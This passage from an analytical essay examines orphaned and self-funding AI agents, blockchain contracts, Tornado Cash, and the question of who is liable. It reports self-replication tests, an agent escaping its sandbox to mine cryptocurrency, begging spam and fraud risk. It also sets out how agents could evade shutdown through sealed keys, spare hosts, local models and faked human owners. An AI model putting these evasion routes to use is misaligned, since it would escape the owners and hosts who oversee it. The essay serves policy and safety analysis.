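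DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* reports that many older financial contracts hold large sums although nobody actively maintains them. Some developers blame the recent attacks on thieves who use AI to search old code for flaws. If they are right, five years without a breach is weaker evidence that a contract is safe than it used to be. Truebit's contract had no public record of an audit, but audits don't guarantee safety. Balancer lost $128 million in November 2025 through a contract that had been running since 2021 and had passed several audits.

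### Tornado Cash and the meaning of property

Governments have also tried to stop people from using a contract that has no administrator. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that hide where ether came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. Anyone with the key can withdraw 100 ether to a different address, and the public record doesn't show which deposit paid for which withdrawal. People use such services to donate to political causes or to hide their savings from thieves, but also to launder stolen money. Tornado Cash's users included the Lazarus Group, a group of hackers working for North Korea.

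At first, the developers could change the pools. They gave up this power in 2020 through what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", which had more than 1,100 participants. This left at least 20 contracts permanently unchangeable. Holders of the TORN token can still vote on optional features but can't change the pools.

In August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, barring Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that the unchangeable pools were not property.

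Willett, who wrote the opinion, started from the ordinary meaning of "property" as something a person can own. Ownership includes at least some control and normally the right to exclude others, and nobody could exclude anyone from the pools. The sanctions kept law-abiding Americans away, but the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

The Treasury's regulations list "contracts" and "services" as kinds of property, so the court considered those too. A contract in law is an agreement between at least two parties, and a user of the pools had no other party to agree with. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. The opinion also holds that services involve human effort. The pools were closer to a tool, which did nothing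 until a user made a deposit or entered a key.

The court makes one technical mistake in its opinion when it states that smart contracts do not require validators, the participants who process Ethereum's transactions. Validators process calls to contracts as well as ordinary payments. If enough of them refused transactions involving the pools, the pools would become unusable in practice. The mistake probably does little harm to the court's conclusion, because validators could obstruct the pools without owning them.

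A district court in Texas ordered the sanctions on Tornado Cash reversed in January 2025, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025), and the Treasury lifted them on 21 March. It did so instead of appealing, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes a statement in which the Treasury described the decision as an exercise of its own discretion, so it did not concede that the court was right.

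The ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit and covers only unchangeable contracts, as Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024) explains. Willett declined to decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it has an "interest" in the pools. The project also has changeable contracts, including one that keeps a register of the middlemen who process withdrawals for a fee. The court's reasoning about the pools doesn't apply to these contracts, because the project's developers could disconnect them.

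Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* finds that the ruling leaves prosecutors' powers largely untouched. By the time of the decision, American prosecutors had charged two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with money laundering, and Dutch authorities had arrested a third, Alexey Pertsev. The developers gave up control in 2020, but they might still be liable for building the pools or for what they did afterwards. Users no longer break the law merely by making a deposit, but the ruling did not remove the Lazarus Group, which was sanctioned before Tornado Cash, from the sanctions list.

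The decision may also encourage developers to give up their keys. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the ruling's distinction between contracts that operators can modify and those that nobody can. The Treasury may be able to sanction a contract that its developer can still modify, but a developer who gives up that power can't repair the next overflow bug. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law and said that changing the law was a job for Congress.

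### Blockchains that charge for storage

Some newer platforms charge fees to keep a program stored instead of storing it permanently, but generally anyone can pay those fees.

Stellar, a payments network that introduced smart contracts in 2024, gives a contract's code and each piece of its data a time to live (TTL), which anyone can pay to extend. When the time runs out, data that the developer has marked as temporary disappears permanently. Everything else goes into an archive, and the contract can't use it until someone pays to restore it, which anyone can do, not just the developer.

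The Internet Computer, another blockchain platform, charges for each program's computation and storage from a prepaid balance of "cycles". These programs, called canisters, can also set timers, so they can run without a transaction to trigger them. When a canister's balance falls below a reserve, by default enough for about 30 days, the canister stops accepting most work. If nobody adds cycles before the balance reaches zero, the network deletes the canister's code and data.

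A canister normally has one or more controllers, who can change, stop or delete it. Developers can remove every controller, much as Tornado Cash's developers did with the pools. Anyone can still add cycles, but nobody can install new code, so a canister without controllers can't be restored once the network has deleted it.

| What runs out | What ends | Who can revive it |
|---|---|---|
| TTL of Stellar's temporary data | The data, permanently | Nobody |
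| TTL of other Stellar data or code | Use of the data or code | Anyone who pays |
| A canister's cycles fall below the reserve | Most of its activity | Anyone who adds cycles |
| A canister's cycles reach zero | Its code and data | A controller can install code again, but the old data is gone |

Ethereum has no equivalent. Since 2025, the computers that run the network have been able to discard some of its oldest transaction history, but this doesn't remove any contracts. Proposals for "state expiry" would move contracts and balances out of active storage if nobody had used them for a long time. A user could bring one back by supplying its old contents with a proof that they were genuine. Ethereum had adopted none of these proposals by the end of 2025. The change is harder than deleting old files because anyone who had left savings untouched for years would need a dependable way to recover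 them.

These limits remove programs that nobody will pay for, but someone may pay for a program without being responsible for it. Suppose C's nightly price check were a canister with a timer and no controllers. If everyone at Ana's firm forgot about it, it would run until its cycles ran out, but a supplier who profited from its orders could keep it running by adding more.

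## Agents that pay for their own running

Most orphans end when somebody stops paying for them. If a server company doesn't get its monthly payment, it switches the machine off, whether or not anyone remembers what the machine was for. C's server is billed to a company card, so the card's expiry date may be C's only time limit.

The exception is a self-funding agent, which pays its running costs from money it holds or earns. Suppose an agent has a balance *B*, costs *c* a day to run and earns *y* a day. If it earns less than it costs, the money lasts for

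$$\frac{B}{c-y}\ \text{days}$$

An agent that has $600, costs $15 a day to run and earns nothing lasts 40 days. If it earns $5 a day it lasts 60 days, and if it earns $14 a day it lasts 600. Once its daily earnings cover its daily costs, money no longer limits how long it can run.

That last step treats income as steady. In practice some days are better than others, and an agent that breaks even on average can still go broke in a bad month. If the daily surplus averages *m* with a standard deviation of *σ*, and each day's result is independent of the last, the chance of ever running out is roughly

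$$e^{-2mB/\sigma^2}$$

An agent whose daily surplus averages $1, with a standard deviation of $20, has about a 5% chance of ever running out of money if it starts with $600 in reserve, and a 74% chance if it starts with $60. If the surplus averages zero, the agent will eventually run out.

A large gift can replace an income. At $15 a day, $1 million lasts more than 180 years. An agent can also reduce *c* by sleeping, as some mobile agents did in the 1990s to save energy. Hu and Fangting point out that running out of money only freezes an agent on a blockchain, and that anyone can revive it years later by adding more.

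### An agent that holds its own keys

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and allocate the resources it needs to keep operating, and can plan and act online, without any person's continuing involvement. Under this definition, the agent works without real-time oversight, covers its costs without a fixed human sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and can change its methods when conditions change. Qu and colleagues accept that no existing system fully meets the definition.

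If A paid from a cryptocurrency wallet instead of the company card, no bank could block its spending, because anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend the money. If A itself created the key, Ana might never have seen it.

Ordinarily, whoever administers the machine A runs on could still read the key from its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor designed to prevent this. A program running inside it can create a key that, according to Hu and Fangting, nobody else can extract or use, not even the person who launched the program. A could then rent its next server with its own money, through an account that Ana can't log in to.

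In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes a market in which agents would bid for computing power from many separate hardware owners and pay through smart contracts. This would let agents avoid cloud companies that require a person's payment details. It is a design for a future system, and Xu acknowledges that today's agents still depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

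Developers who want to profit from an agent have a reason not to give up all control. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money between a developer and an agent that copies itself. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer gets neither income nor control. In an intermediate arrangement, each copy keeps enough to run on and passes part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Of these, the intermediate one is more worrying because copies orphaned by the developer's death would still have money to run.

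There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, slightly more than the $24 a day it would cost to run one cheap model continuously at its supplier's quoted rate of about a dollar an hour. But the blog agent's own costs are unknown, and one good week doesn't show that it can earn that much regularly. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which an agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a lot since then, so live experiments from 2026 are more informative.

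### OpenLife's six agents

In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues gave six agents the goal of staying running and observed them for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had long-term memory and internet access. Two used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT, and one used a smaller model on a local machine. Each call to a model reduced an agent's budget, and the researchers considered an agent dead when its budget ran out.

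The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day.

Some of the early spending achieved nothing. One agent's heartbeat woke it every five minutes through the night. Each time, it spent a few cents reading its diary and re-establishing its identity, then went back to sleep. This used up most of its daily budget until the researchers lengthened the interval. They later let the agents set the interval themselves.

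The one sale came from the same agent, called sami. Around day 79 it collected its essays into a short book and put it up for sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of one day's allowance. The agent didn't discover the sale until about a day later.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the poor earnings. First, websites often require a phone number or a CAPTCHA, and some ways of making money were closed to the agents. Second, the agents were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding problems worth solving for their own survival. A stronger model might get better at finding such problems but still face the same barriers to access.

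People helped the agents throughout. The researchers created accounts, repaired failures and added features that the agents requested, and a seventh agent changed the software under human supervision. The agents failed to break even despite this help, and an agent whose owner had died would have had less of it. The help also means that the $5 sale doesn't show what an agent could earn alone.

The researchers had also rewritten the agents' instructions. OpenClaw's standard text described the agent as a personal assistant and included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, they replaced this with a description of the agent as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels in its transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". The share of activity that the agents started without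 a prompt then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that emerged on its own.

OpenLife is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary orphan would start trying to support itself. If Ana's company card stopped working, C might report an error and wait, because its job is to buy supplies. But changing an agent's aim took only an edit to its text files, and OpenClaw agents can edit some of those files themselves.

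The six agents prepared for losing their computers by building what they called an Escape Pod protocol. It lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to another machine only after the group agrees that the agent's host machine has died. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to bypass containment or seize resources. The researchers could halt any agent at any time, so none of the six had outlived or escaped the people responsible for it.

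### Selling tokens and asking for donations

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, has agents that raise money by issuing and selling tokens rather than by working. They have their own wallets, with keys sealed in secure hardware, and they create successor agents. According to Hu and Fangting, a case study of the project recorded some agents surviving and others dying out under real market pressure, while descendants came to behave differently from one another. Agents also exploited quirks of the platform for gain.

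This is better evidence of persistence than OpenLife's single sale, but the money came mostly from speculation. Qu and colleagues note that such projects usually depend on issuing joke currencies, so one change in a platform's rules could end their income. Buyers may also lose interest. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC called a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline. An agent that was popular for a month could in principle earn enough to cover its running costs for decades.

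In September 2026, many people began receiving emails from agents on iLands, a platform where users set up agents that can pay for their own computing by selling services. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the offers, including fact-checking an article for $20 and describing footage from surveillance cameras exposed on the internet. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Most were requests for donations or payment for work.

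In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) describes an email from an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun wrote that its service had received no orders in 26 days. Such emails are a biased sample, because an agent with plenty of customers has less reason to write to journalists. An agent may also claim to be poor to attract buyers. Still, the emails are consistent with OpenLife's result that offering a service is much easier than finding a buyer.

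New agents on iLands start with credit worth roughly $3 to $10 of computing, and the average agent spends about 23 cents a day, according to a statement by its founder, Kaixin Tang, that the journalist Smith (2026) reposted. At that rate, an agent with no income would run out in 13 to 43 days. Tang said that only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out and entered a recoverable state called Deep Rest. But the company was covering much of the cost, and Tang didn't give the agents' ages, so we can't conclude from the low number that the others were supporting themselves.

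At 23 cents a day, one $20 donation would keep an agent running for 87 days. An agent that sent ten emails a day would need only one recipient in 870 to donate that much. Running it may cost more than iLands charges, but the arithmetic resembles that of ordinary spam, which can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". If so, thousands of people set up agents that needed money, and the agents began asking for it by email without being told to. The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was reviewing limits on how often agents could send emails.

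Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may find that fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think safety training would reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Copies that run on other people's machines

An agent that steals computing power has almost no running costs, so it can keep running without earning anything. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. If an agent could also copy itself onto strangers' machines, nobody could stop it by cutting off payment for its computing.

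In earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Models seem to have improved quickly since then. An expert quoted by Live Science said that the success rate of Anthropic's leading models on one replication test rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months, and that of OpenAI's from zero to 33%.

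Those are large models that normally need a data centre. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. They found that small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, completed the whole sequence in four of five trials of a simplified test.

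Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that their study did not demonstrate a full self-replicator. They treat the success rate as an upper bound because the test machines were easier to enter than many real ones. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

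*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a sharper criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux. He objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents and told them to spread, and concludes that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". This is a fair objection to treating the result as a sign of what agents want to do, but it matters less for judging what they could do, since a malicious person could give the same instruction.

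Qu and colleagues' condition for a family of copies to survive matches the infection model for Conficker, with shutdowns in place of cleaning. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about 21% of the copies each day to stop the growth.

### A standard that requires an heir

Hu and Fangting's Agent Inheritance Protocol is fiction in the form of a draft technical standard for Ethereum, dated 20 February 2035. Its main rule, meant to keep a person attached to every self-funding agent, is that every AI agent on the blockchain must have a human owner and a designated heir.

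Suppose Ana owned a trading agent under this standard. While alive, she would name an heir and could change her mind. Once a registry of deaths recorded that she had died, the heir would have a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir did nothing, people registered as human would vote for a new owner. If too few voted, the agent would pass to a collectively managed commons. The same steps would apply if Ana lost her keys, or if the owner were an organisation whose members had stopped voting.

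The draft borrows from an Ethereum proposal that lets people leave tokens to an heir. Unlike tokens, an agent keeps trading while people argue over a will. Hu and Fangting also don't say what happens if nobody will accept an agent, which might be the usual outcome for one that loses money or attracts lawsuits.

The commons is the least developed part. It would make a large group the agent's nominal owner, but if nobody in that group has agreed to supervise the agent, this is not much better than having a sponsor who has never heard of it.

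### False deaths and false humans

Hu and Fangting tested the standard by playing both its designers and its attackers, with help from language models. As attackers, they first targeted the registry of deaths. By forging certificates or bribing the people who confirm a death, a thief could have Ana declared dead while she was still alive and take over her agent. An attacker could also block the report of a real death, so that whoever had her keys could keep collecting the agent's earnings. If a valuable agent passes automatically to someone when Ana dies, that person has a motive to kill her. Ordinary inheritance and life insurance create the same motive, but a blockchain can pay out without anyone investigating the death.

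The designers responded by requiring several independent witnesses, each of whom would put up money as a guarantee, and by adding a waiting period for Ana to prove she was alive. These measures help, but a longer wait that gives Ana more time to object also leaves an agent unsupervised for longer if its owner really has died. Hu and Fangting mention a dead-man's switch as another form of proof, which would treat an owner's silence as death. It works like a lease and has the same weakness, since Ana might be silent only because she is in hospital.

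In the other attack, the agent buys identity credentials on the black market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and sets up a shell organisation to act as its owner. It then names one of its own wallets as its heir. When its real owner dies, ownership of the agent passes to that wallet, and the registry lists a verified human owner whom nobody can meet.

Hu and Fangting argue that this contest has no final fix. Designers can always make the test of humanity stricter, but each improvement makes a verified identity more valuable and so more worth faking. Stricter tests also bring back the courts, notaries and registrars that blockchains were meant to avoid. And the rule binds only agents whose developers choose to follow it.

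The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it comes from a thought experiment and includes no cost estimate. Banks' checks stop a great deal of identity fraud, though they have never eliminated it. If faking an owner costs $5,000, an agent earning a few dollars a month can't afford it. OpenLife's agents needed people to open their accounts for them. The protocol would probably work best for the orphans left by ordinary deaths and lost keys, and worst for a rich agent designed to escape.

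### Where outsiders could step in

An owner who has lost control of a self-funding agent may still be able to ask for help from the companies it deals with.

| Outsider | What it could do | How the agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing host | Switch off the machine | Keep a copy with another host |
| Model provider | Refuse the agent's requests | Use another provider, or run its own model |
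| Cryptocurrency exchange | Refuse to change its money into dollars | Earn and spend in cryptocurrency |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the agent's tokens | Hold a currency that has no issuer |

The host has the most direct power over an agent, because every agent runs on somebody's machine. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money but only one host stops when that host switches it off. Sealing the key in hardware doesn't prevent this, and may make the shutdown more final if the agent has no backup, because nobody can then spend the money.

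Getting the host to act is difficult. Hosts used to notice an orphan when its bill went unpaid, but a self-funding agent pays on time and looks like a good customer. A host would normally learn about the problem only from a complaint. It could then write to the owner and suspend the agent if nobody replied, as a firm might do with an orphaned server. But an agent with an email account, unlike a server, can reply that all is well. The host could insist on a payment card in a real customer's name, but C would pass that test with the company card.

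A model provider can see the agent's requests, so it has a better chance of noticing that nobody is in charge. Three companies supplied the models for five of OpenLife's six agents. But some services resell access to many models and accept cryptocurrency, and if an agent uses one, the provider may see only the reseller. The sixth agent used a local model, so it needed no provider, and small models are improving.

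Exchanges matter when an agent earns in one currency and has to spend in another. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents its server with cryptocurrency can avoid them. Qu and colleagues list several services that already make this possible, so exchanges will probably become less useful as a point of control.

A stablecoin is a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and the company that issues it may be able to freeze the tokens at a particular address. Freezing reduces *B* to zero for every copy of the agent that uses that wallet, wherever the copies run, but it doesn't stop the agent from collecting new income at another address. It also hurts anyone the agent owed money to, including people it had hired. The agent could hold ether instead of a stablecoin, but its reserves would rise and fall with ether's price. If ether halved in value, a 40-day reserve would last 20 days.

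Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. That degree of control would be enough for most orphaned agents, because an agent that lost its owner by accident is unlikely to have arranged a second host, a spare model and a reserve that can't be frozen. A single company runs the iLands platform and pays much of the cost of running its agents, so it could stop more than 27,000 of them by ending the subsidy.

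## Who is legally responsible when the owner is dead, dissolved or unknown

Shutting down an orphaned agent doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. Suppose C orders $40,000 of desks from a small joinery, which delivers them to an office that has closed, and nobody pays. As long as Ana's firm exists, the joinery can bill it, because an employee's departure doesn't cancel her employer's debts. The joinery is worse off if Ana was a sole trader who has since died, or if the firm has gone bankrupt and been dissolved. It is worse off still if it has only C's email address and can't find out who was behind C.

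### Software is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal and can bind the principal to contracts with outsiders. Both must be persons, a category that includes companies, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under this view, C is Ana's instrument rather than her agent, and while she is alive, the orders it places are legally hers, even if she would not have expected them.

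Under the Restatement, if Ana, the sole trader, had employed a human buyer, the buyer's authority would have ended once the buyer learned of her death. A buyer who knew and kept ordering could be personally liable to the suppliers, because anyone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. The rule therefore gives a human buyer a good reason to stop, but it gives C none, because C has no legal authority to lose and no money of its own to pay damages with.

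The joinery may not have a contract. An offer generally lapses when the person making it dies, and C's order looks like an offer from Ana, who was already dead. The joinery could probably recover the desks, or their value if Ana's estate kept them, but perhaps not the agreed price.

*Machines Without Principals* questions whether agency concepts still work for autonomous machines. A human agent who defies instructions and goes off on a "frolic" stops being an agent in the ordinary legal sense, and the article argues that the same would be true of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. C is different because it is still following its instructions, although the person who gave them no longer exists.

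### What passes to an executor, a liquidator or the state

When Ana dies, an executor collects what she owned and pays what she owed. Debts that her agents ran up before her death come out of the estate, and her heirs don't have to make up any shortfall. Liability for orders placed after her death is less clear. An executor who knows about C and lets it go on trading can be personally liable, usually with a right to repayment from the estate, but one who has never heard of C has probably done nothing wrong. Weeks or months can also pass before anyone takes charge. In England, if there is no will, the property passes in the meantime to the Public Trustee, an official who holds it in name only and won't look for nightly jobs.

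If the firm is insolvent, a liquidator takes control of its assets. British liquidators can disclaim property that would cost more than it is worth, and American bankruptcy trustees can abandon it. The one person with clear legal power to stop C might therefore abandon it to save money. Courts have restricted this for dangerous property. In *Midlantic* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in breach of rules that protect the public from identified hazards. In *Redwater* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada required an insolvent oil company's estate to pay for cleaning up its wells before it paid other creditors. Neither case involved software. They would support a good argument against abandoning an agent that controls medical equipment, but a weak one if the agent buys desks.

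Harm done after a liquidator takes over can give the victim a stronger claim than harm done before. In *Reading v. Brown* (1968), the US Supreme Court treated fire damage caused by a court-appointed receiver's negligence as an expense of the bankruptcy, which is paid before ordinary debts. If an American trustee knew about C and carelessly left it running, the joinery might be paid before suppliers who had delivered a month earlier.

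After the firm is dissolved, any remaining property passes to the Crown under British law as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. The Crown can disclaim the property, and it doesn't take on the company's debts. The joinery could ask a court to restore the company to the register, usually within six years, but it would then be suing a company with no assets. Hu and Fangting borrow *bona vacantia* for their imagined commons, which also leaves no one to take on the liability.

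### Disputes where the owner is known

Identifying the owner may not settle who is liable. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, so the owners were known. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) found lawyers divided. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, noted that the main American computer crime law refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally", and thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, thought reckless testing could be enough for a case. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI was being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considered liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

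Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule only helps people who have somebody to sue, so it doesn't help the joinery if all it has is an email address.

### Five candidates for the joinery's bill

| Candidate | Fair to charge? | Able to prevent the harm? | Able to pay? |
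|---|---|---|---|
| Last owner (the firm) | Yes, it had the benefit of C's work | Yes, but mostly before it lost track of C | Only if it still exists and is solvent |
| Whoever launched it (Ana) | Rarely, if she was doing her job | Yes, by setting limits and leaving records | Probably not in full |
| Developer | If a defect caused the order | Yes, for every customer at once | A large company can, volunteers can't |
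| Host | After it has ignored a warning | Yes, by switching off the server | Usually |
| Compensation fund | To the victim, yes; less so to careful owners who pay into it | No | Yes, if it has a steady income |

The last owner is the natural first choice to hold responsible. Strict liability would also give owners a reason to set an expiry date for the process while they still can. But that incentive can't influence an owner who has died or gone bankrupt, and these are the cases in which someone else most needs to be responsible.

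Making Ana pay personally would be harsh if she launched agent A as part of her job, since employers normally bear the cost of mistakes their employees make at work. It would be fairer if she had set up the agent for her own purposes. But a victim may not be able to find the person who launched an agent, as Scott Shambaugh discovered.

The developer could prevent many orphaned agents by making agents stop by default unless someone renews them. If it didn't, it might fairly share the blame. Making it pay for every orphaned agent would be harder to justify, because it can't know when the person responsible for an agent has resigned, and careful customers would bear the cost through higher prices.

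The server company could stop C today, but holding it liable from the start would push it to investigate all its customers. A better rule would make it responsible for what happens after it ignores a credible complaint. Existing law leans this way. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* notes that a host is generally liable if it knowingly facilitates illegal activity. A complaint-based rule wouldn't help with the contracts in *Van Loon*, which have no single host to receive the complaint.

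A compensation fund would pay claims when no one else is left to pay them. Britain has one for road accidents, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which uses money from motor insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A fund for AI agents could work similarly, and could sue the owner if one was found later. It would need to limit claims for unpaid bills, or suppliers would have little reason to check whom they were dealing with.

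### What the EU directive would cover

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even without proof that they were careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim compensation from an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases from a distributor or online marketplace. A patient who fell ill because a defective freezer monitor let a vaccine spoil could bring a claim under these rules.

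The joinery couldn't claim for an unpaid invoice under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property and lost data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many volunteer developers of agent software. Liability also requires a defective product, and C may have worked exactly as designed.

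Article 8(5) of the EU's 2024 product liability directive covers victims who can't get compensation because nobody is liable under the directive, or because those liable are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, but they don't have to. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, so they won't apply to agents already orphaned by then. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

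The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law* in 2025. The paper warns of liability gaps, in which an AI system causes harm but no natural or legal person is responsible. It raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be sued themselves. The Commission presents this as a radical option and does not recommend it.

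### A company with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law already allows something close to this through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called "members", and a private operating agreement sets its internal rules. Ana would form an LLC with herself as the only member and have it adopt an operating agreement that requires it to act as A decides. She would transfer A's equipment and any relevant intellectual property to the LLC, and then resign. The LLC would then have no members, but it could still make contracts, own property, sue and be sued.

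Bayern's main critic is Scherer (2018). One objection in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* is that New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the same law lets an LLC survive for a time without members. Many states' laws follow a model act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* notes that the act doesn't list this 90-day rule among those an operating agreement can't change, but says it is uncertain whether such a company could lawfully continue after the 90 days.

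Bayern also offers ways around the objection. Ana could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and resign from both, so each would still have a member. Or she could recruit 1,000 near-strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so A would stay in control. A court might refuse to honour such arrangements, but someone would first have to discover them, and operating agreements are usually private. Only one state needs to permit them, because the others normally accept the home state's rules on a company's internal affairs.

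In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepts that the technique works and finds it alarming. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that human survival may depend on rejecting it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, but these may not prevent the technique, because the legal person is the company, not the software.

The joinery could at least sue a memberless company without having to identify an owner. If A didn't arrange for a lawyer, the joinery might even win by default. But it could collect only what the company had, and someone who wanted to avoid paying for an agent's mistakes would leave very little there. A company could also become memberless by accident, since Technical.ly notes that in some states an LLC can be left without members because all the partners have died.

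### Owned, wild or feral

Animals are an older example of property that acts on its own, and liability for the harm they do depends on how the law classifies them. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016) suggests applying some of the rules on animals to AI. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for any harm it does, however careful they were. A dog's owner is traditionally liable only if they were careless or had reason to know the dog was dangerous, though many places now have stricter rules. A wild animal that nobody has captured has no owner, so its victims bear their own losses.

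Hu and Fangting call agents without principals "feral", like domestic animals that have returned to the wild. They observe that accountability depends on how the law classifies an animal rather than what it can do. For example, American law protects wild mustangs as heritage, while officials exterminate feral pigs as pests.

Copying these rules directly would reward owners for losing control of their agents, because nobody would be liable for the harm a "wild" agent caused. To avoid this, the law would have to penalise abandonment, as it often does with pets, and keep the last owner liable for the abandoned agent.

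Stone and Stone (2025), in *Python Hunting*, propose a test for abandonment. They compare abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Everglades. A regulator would tell the registered owner to have the machine carry out an instruction within a fixed time. If the machine didn't, the regulator could treat it as abandoned. The test might be annual for a harmless machine and continuous for a dangerous one. At Ana's firm, the test would identify A as abandoned if nobody knew how to give A instructions, but a thief with Ana's password would pass it.

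*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* considers who owns a feral agent. It starts with the rule that a newborn animal belongs to its mother's owner, which would make the firm the owner of D even though nobody there has heard of it. If nobody can trace an agent, but it is on a private server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it. An untraceable agent on a commercial cloud should belong to whoever first gains decrypted access to it, just as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. The article rejects automatic state ownership because the state would control nothing until somebody secured the agent, and the state's claim would discourage others from trying. If an agent isn't worth catching, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

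This would require changes to hacking laws, and someone hunting for ownerless agents might seize one whose owner was on holiday. Even police needed a warrant to delete PlugX, which was useless to the owners of the infected computers. The rule must also specify who pays an agent's old debts. Nobody would want to capture C if they then had to pay the joinery $40,000, but without that requirement the joinery would still bear the loss. Bounties are a reasonable way to pay for stopping agents, but they don't compensate victims.

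### Deposits, insurance and abandoned oil wells

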